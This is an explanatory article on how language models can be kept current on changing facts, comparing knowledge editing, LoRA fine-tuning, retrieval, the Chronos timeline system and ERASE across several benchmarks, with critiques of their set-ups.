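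No editing method did better than the unedited model on one-date questions. WISE, the best of them, got one fewer right than the unedited model. ROME and MEMIT also damaged what the model already knew. Its correct answers on history fell from 51 to 12 with ROME and to 28 with MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to overwriting. An edit gives a subject one answer, so the answer for June replaces the one for March. In their example, the model edited with WISE named Musk as the richest person on all five dates they asked about in 2024, although he held the title on only two. But Musk was already the richest person when Llama's training data ended, and the WISE scores almost match the unedited model's in every column. The edits may have had no effect, leaving the model with its old answer, "Musk".

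The model updated with LoRA learned single facts well but could rarely combine them. It answered 71 percent of the questions about one date but only 4 percent of those about several dates, although the training facts contained the answers to both. It also lost 12 of its 51 correct answers on history and about five points on common sense.

Retrieval beat fine-tuning, but its task was easy because the index held only 513 one-line facts, and the team had written each single-date question from one of them. In DeepMind's tests on 2020 news, the search had to find the right passage among 47.6 million. There too, adding new articles to the index helped far more than updating the generator.

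### Why retrieval did badly on history

Plain retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the history questions from 61.26 percent to 9.91 percent. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the drop cannot be due to forgetting.

The set-up most likely caused the fall. Every fact in the index dates from 2024 or 2025, so it contains no answers to questions about earlier years. The prompt also tells the model to use only the retrieved facts. Asked about March 2014, the model receives lines about Musk, Arnault and Bezos and isn't allowed to use what it learned in training about Bill Gates. With the same instruction, GPT-4o lost only about 2.5 points on common sense, where the prompt lists the possible answers. Liu and colleagues don't identify a cause and treat the fall as a weakness of retrieval in general.

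A fairer test would have put older facts in the index or let the model answer from memory when the search found nothing suitable. Still, some companies instruct their chatbots to answer only from company documents, and those chatbots should show the same loss on questions the documents don't cover. LoRA's loss on history is harder to repair because the training changed the weights.

### How Chronos works

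Chronos answers a question in five steps:

1. The language model extracts the names in the question and the period it concerns, and rewrites the question without dates.
2. For each name, a search picks the four facts with the highest combined score for similarity and date.
3. The program sorts these facts by date. The model adds relevant events that it remembers from the period in question, which the team calls history reconstruction.
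4. The model looks for gaps and either searches again or adds a missing fact itself. The program then links all events that involve the same person or thing into a chain. The result is the event evolution graph.
5. The model reads the overall timeline and the separate chains, reasons step by step and answers.

In the Oracle example, the search found that Ellison became the richest person on 10 September 2025 and that Oracle's share price jumped the same day. The retrieved facts did not connect the two events. In the fourth step, the model completed the answer by adding that Ellison co-founded Oracle.

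The search in the second step uses this score:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the number of days between the fact and the period in the question, or zero if the fact falls inside the period. The constant τ sets how fast a fact loses value as Δ grows, and α sets the weight of similarity relative to time.

If α is 0.5 and τ is 30 days, a fact with a similarity of 0.8 that lies 30 days outside the period scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.58. A fact with a similarity of 0.7 inside the period scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, so it ranks higher.

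Liu and colleagues chose much milder settings, with α at 0.75 and τ at 180 days, which reverse the order. The fact outside the period now scores 0.6 + 0.25 × exp(−30/180) = 0.81, and the one inside scores 0.525 + 0.25 = 0.775. With these settings, a fact 30 days outside the period ranks above one inside it if its similarity is higher by just over 0.05.

The formula also treats every fact as an event on one day, whereas many facts stay true until something changes them. The answer to the question about 20 August 2025 comes from Musk's return to first place on 8 June 2024. That was 438 days before the date in the question, so the fact gets a time score of only 0.09. Ellison's single day at the top, 21 days after the date, gets 0.89. Chronos can still answer correctly because it retrieves several facts per name and sorts them, which lets the model identify who held the title in August. With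 a longer list of changes, the right fact could drop out of the top four.

### What each part of Chronos contributes

With GPT-4o, Chronos answered 96.30 percent of the one-date questions correctly, compared with 86.74 percent for plain retrieval. Its lead was larger on questions involving several dates (66.51 percent against 50.46) and on those involving several sources (71.19 percent against 25.42). The team then removed parts of Chronos one at a time.

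| GPT-4o with Chronos | History | One date | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 63.96 | 96.30 | 66.51 | 71.19 |
| Without dates in the search score | 62.16 | 92.01 | 57.80 | 59.32 |
| Without history reconstruction | 6.31 | 97.66 | 67.43 | 72.89 |
| Without filling gaps | 62.16 | 92.53 | 55.05 | 52.54 |
| Without the overall timeline | 61.26 | 90.25 | 58.26 | 55.93 |
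| Without the separate chains | 60.36 | 89.86 | 49.54 | 50.85 |

Without history reconstruction, accuracy on history falls to 6.31 percent, lower than with plain retrieval, which supports the explanation that the index and the prompt caused the loss. History reconstruction only has the model write down what it recalls, and with it GPT-4o scores 63.96 percent, about the same as the 61.26 percent it scored without retrieval. The step slightly lowers the other three scores, perhaps because some recalled events are irrelevant or wrong.

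The other parts mainly help with questions that need several facts. The separate chains help most, adding 17 points on questions that involve several dates and 20 points (about 12 of 59 questions) on those that involve several sources.

Some of Chronos's lead over plain retrieval comes from differences unrelated to the graph. The Chronos prompt lets the model reason before it answers, while the plain retrieval prompt forbids reasoning in the reply. Chronos also retrieves four facts for each name, whereas plain retrieval supplies four in total, so a model with plain retrieval never sees all five of the 2024 facts about the richest person. Chronos needs several model calls per question, and the team doesn't report the cost.

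The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1, are old, with training data that ended between August and December 2023. The benchmark requires models trained before the events it covers, because a model that already knew the facts would need no update. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends six months after the last fact in the set, so testing ways to update it would require newer facts. Current models also reason much better over several documents than GPT-4o did, so plain retrieval would probably do better with them on the questions that combine facts.

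### Half a million edits

Real updates involve far more than 513 facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared copies of the Wikidata database from February to July 2024 to build WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers. They updated five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in eight steps.

ROME and MEMIT broke the models within the first few hundred edits, which is consistent with the damage after 513 edits in the Liu test. WISE did not collapse, but its accuracy fell steadily over the first 10,000 edits to the unedited model's level.

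LoRA fine-tuning did well for about 100,000 edits and then declined, eventually to the original model's accuracy or below. Merging the newly trained LoRA matrices with the earlier ones after each step fixed much of this. The merged version learned less at first, but it overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 edits and forgot very little.

Retrieval was the most accurate method and at most doubled the time per answer. Its memory contained the test questions and their answers, so it scored almost perfectly on them. A better measure is its accuracy on reworded questions (78.64 percent) and on questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate (66.16 percent).

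Retrieval hardly helped with questions that join two facts. One asks who makes the product that podcasts are named after. The answer is Apple, which makes the iPod, but the question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar text has trouble finding that second fact. The search found both facts for only 10 percent of these questions.

WikiBigEdit is a better measure of each method's capacity than of change in the world. Many of its "changes" are old facts that an editor had just added to Wikidata, such as the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who lived around 1100. The dataset also excludes every case in which a subject had more than one answer, so it contains nothing like the list of richest people.

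### Outdated documents in the index

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025) measured how much outdated answers in an index harm a model's accuracy. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to produce 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, an outdated answer and a supporting sentence for both. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing 0 and a wrong answer −1. The prompt gave the model the current date and the date of every passage, and told it to prefer current information.

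The table shows the average score, multiplied by 100, when the model receives one correct and two irrelevant passages, and when it also receives one outdated passage in different positions.

| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage | 88.74 | 84.49 | 73.13 |
| One outdated, sorted by relevance | 66.22 | 49.14 | 33.83 |
| One outdated, newest first | 78.56 | 44.38 | 4.92 |
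| One outdated, oldest first | 54.39 | 41.58 | 48.29 |

One outdated passage lowered the score much more than irrelevant passages did. For the largest model, going from two to six irrelevant passages lowered it by less than one point. The best passage order depends on the model, so developers have to test it for each one. Llama-70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did far better with the newest last.

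Weighting the search by date only partly solves the problem of outdated results. Without it, the top five results included a correct document for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. Giving older documents less weight cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50 percent, but it also cut the share with a correct one to 70 percent, because many documents with the correct answer are fairly old.

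HoH covers only one kind of conflict, in which the outdated documents are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all of these documents predate the correct one. A model could therefore answer almost every question correctly by always choosing the newest document, but this rule fails on the open web.

Another approach is to clean the index when new documents arrive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, do this with a method called ERASE, which stores short factual sentences, each with a record of when it was true. When a new article comes in, ERASE works as follows:

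1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the article.
2. A language model decides whether the article supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false.
3. For each fact that has become false, the model tries to write a corrected version. After the death of Elizabeth II, "Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland" becomes a sentence about Charles III.
4. The model extracts the article's new facts and adds them.

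The test had 1,409 questions about news from November 2021 to April 2024. After the models had received all the articles, ERASE was about 13 points more accurate than plain retrieval with Mixtral-8x7B and about 6 points more accurate with Llama-3-8B.

In a second test, on invented conversations, Llama-3-8B scored 55.2 percent with plain retrieval on questions whose answers had changed at least twice. It scored 62.0 percent when the index held short facts instead of passages, and 65.2 percent with ERASE, which also edits the facts. Splitting the text into facts accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and editing those facts for the rest. On questions whose answers had not changed, ERASE scored slightly below plain retrieval. When one change affected other facts, as when a new job also means new colleagues, editing brought no gain over storing short facts.

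ERASE suits questions about the present. When it rewrites a fact, the corrected version replaces the old entry, so it may have nothing to retrieve for a later question about who was head of state in 2020. Chronos keeps every dated fact, which makes such questions answerable, but the model must resolve conflicting facts each time. ERASE also calls a language model for every incoming document. The ERASE paper argues that this is worthwhile because people ask questions far more often than they publish documents, but warns that mistaken edits could accumulate.

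### Current models with web search

Tests on questions about the present also go out of date. RealTime QA, an early benchmark, published about ten new questions at a time, based on news quizzes. The best systems with retrieval answered roughly 70 to 80 percent correctly on comparable tasks, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. FreshQA instead has 600 fixed questions, and its makers update the answers when the world changes.

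Newer models can answer most of FreshQA from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, without internet access, answered 72.2 percent of the questions correctly, and 47.4 percent of those whose answers change fastest. The reference answers are also hard to keep current. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in a collection that includes FreshQA questions, and 76 percent of the errors they found were answers that had since changed.

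Zhang and colleagues make new questions from recent news. On 200 questions about events of November and December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5 percent without search, 74.0 percent with the team's search program and 90.0 percent with OpenAI's. Some of its correct answers without search were good guesses. When asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, for example, several models inferred that it was the CIA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0 percent with the team's program and 40.0 percent with Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because the companies' programs had no fixed limit on searches, but the choice of search program matters as much as the choice of model.

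The chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* had an easier test, with five options per question about that day's BBC news. The best four answered over 90 percent correctly in February 2026. Without search, scores fell to between 51 and 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the search missed the right article, whereas in Hu and colleagues' tests the main problem for the best systems was conflicting pages. Much of this difference comes from the questions. A detail from one morning's article has few competing versions online, so the main difficulty is finding the article, but there are many competing versions of who holds a record or an office.

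A model with a search tool also has to decide to use it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of questions about news from after their cutoffs, and on only 2 of 200 questions they could answer from memory. The models were partly reacting to how the questions sounded. These figures don't cover the harder case of a question that sounds ordinary but has a new answer.

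Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including club transfers, company results, deaths and drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models in its series, correctly answered 23.3 percent of the questions it attempted without search and 93.5 percent with it. This is the clearest recent evidence that retrieval can make up for an old training cutoff.

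The remaining errors often come from how the model uses the results. Asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes. It relied on an old article on PayPal's site, but Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. With OpenAI's search, Luna answered from the short extracts in the result list 53.6 percent of the time.

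To compare models, Walters and colleagues gave seven model set-ups the same ten results for each question. When the model opened no page, 6.4 percent of answers were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. The gap overstates the benefit of opening pages, because the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often.

In a controlled test, three models had to say whether 50 athletes still played for their former clubs. When Google's Gemma-4-31B had to search, it accepted the old club in 14 cases, all without opening a page. With the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, it made no such mistakes. The page cut errors from 11 to 1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 to 8 for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model.

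The team then looked at how the models ranked the old and new clubs internally when the prompt gave a list of facts naming the old club, followed by the page. In the cases that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few, so the model gave the old answer even though it had picked up the new fact from the page.
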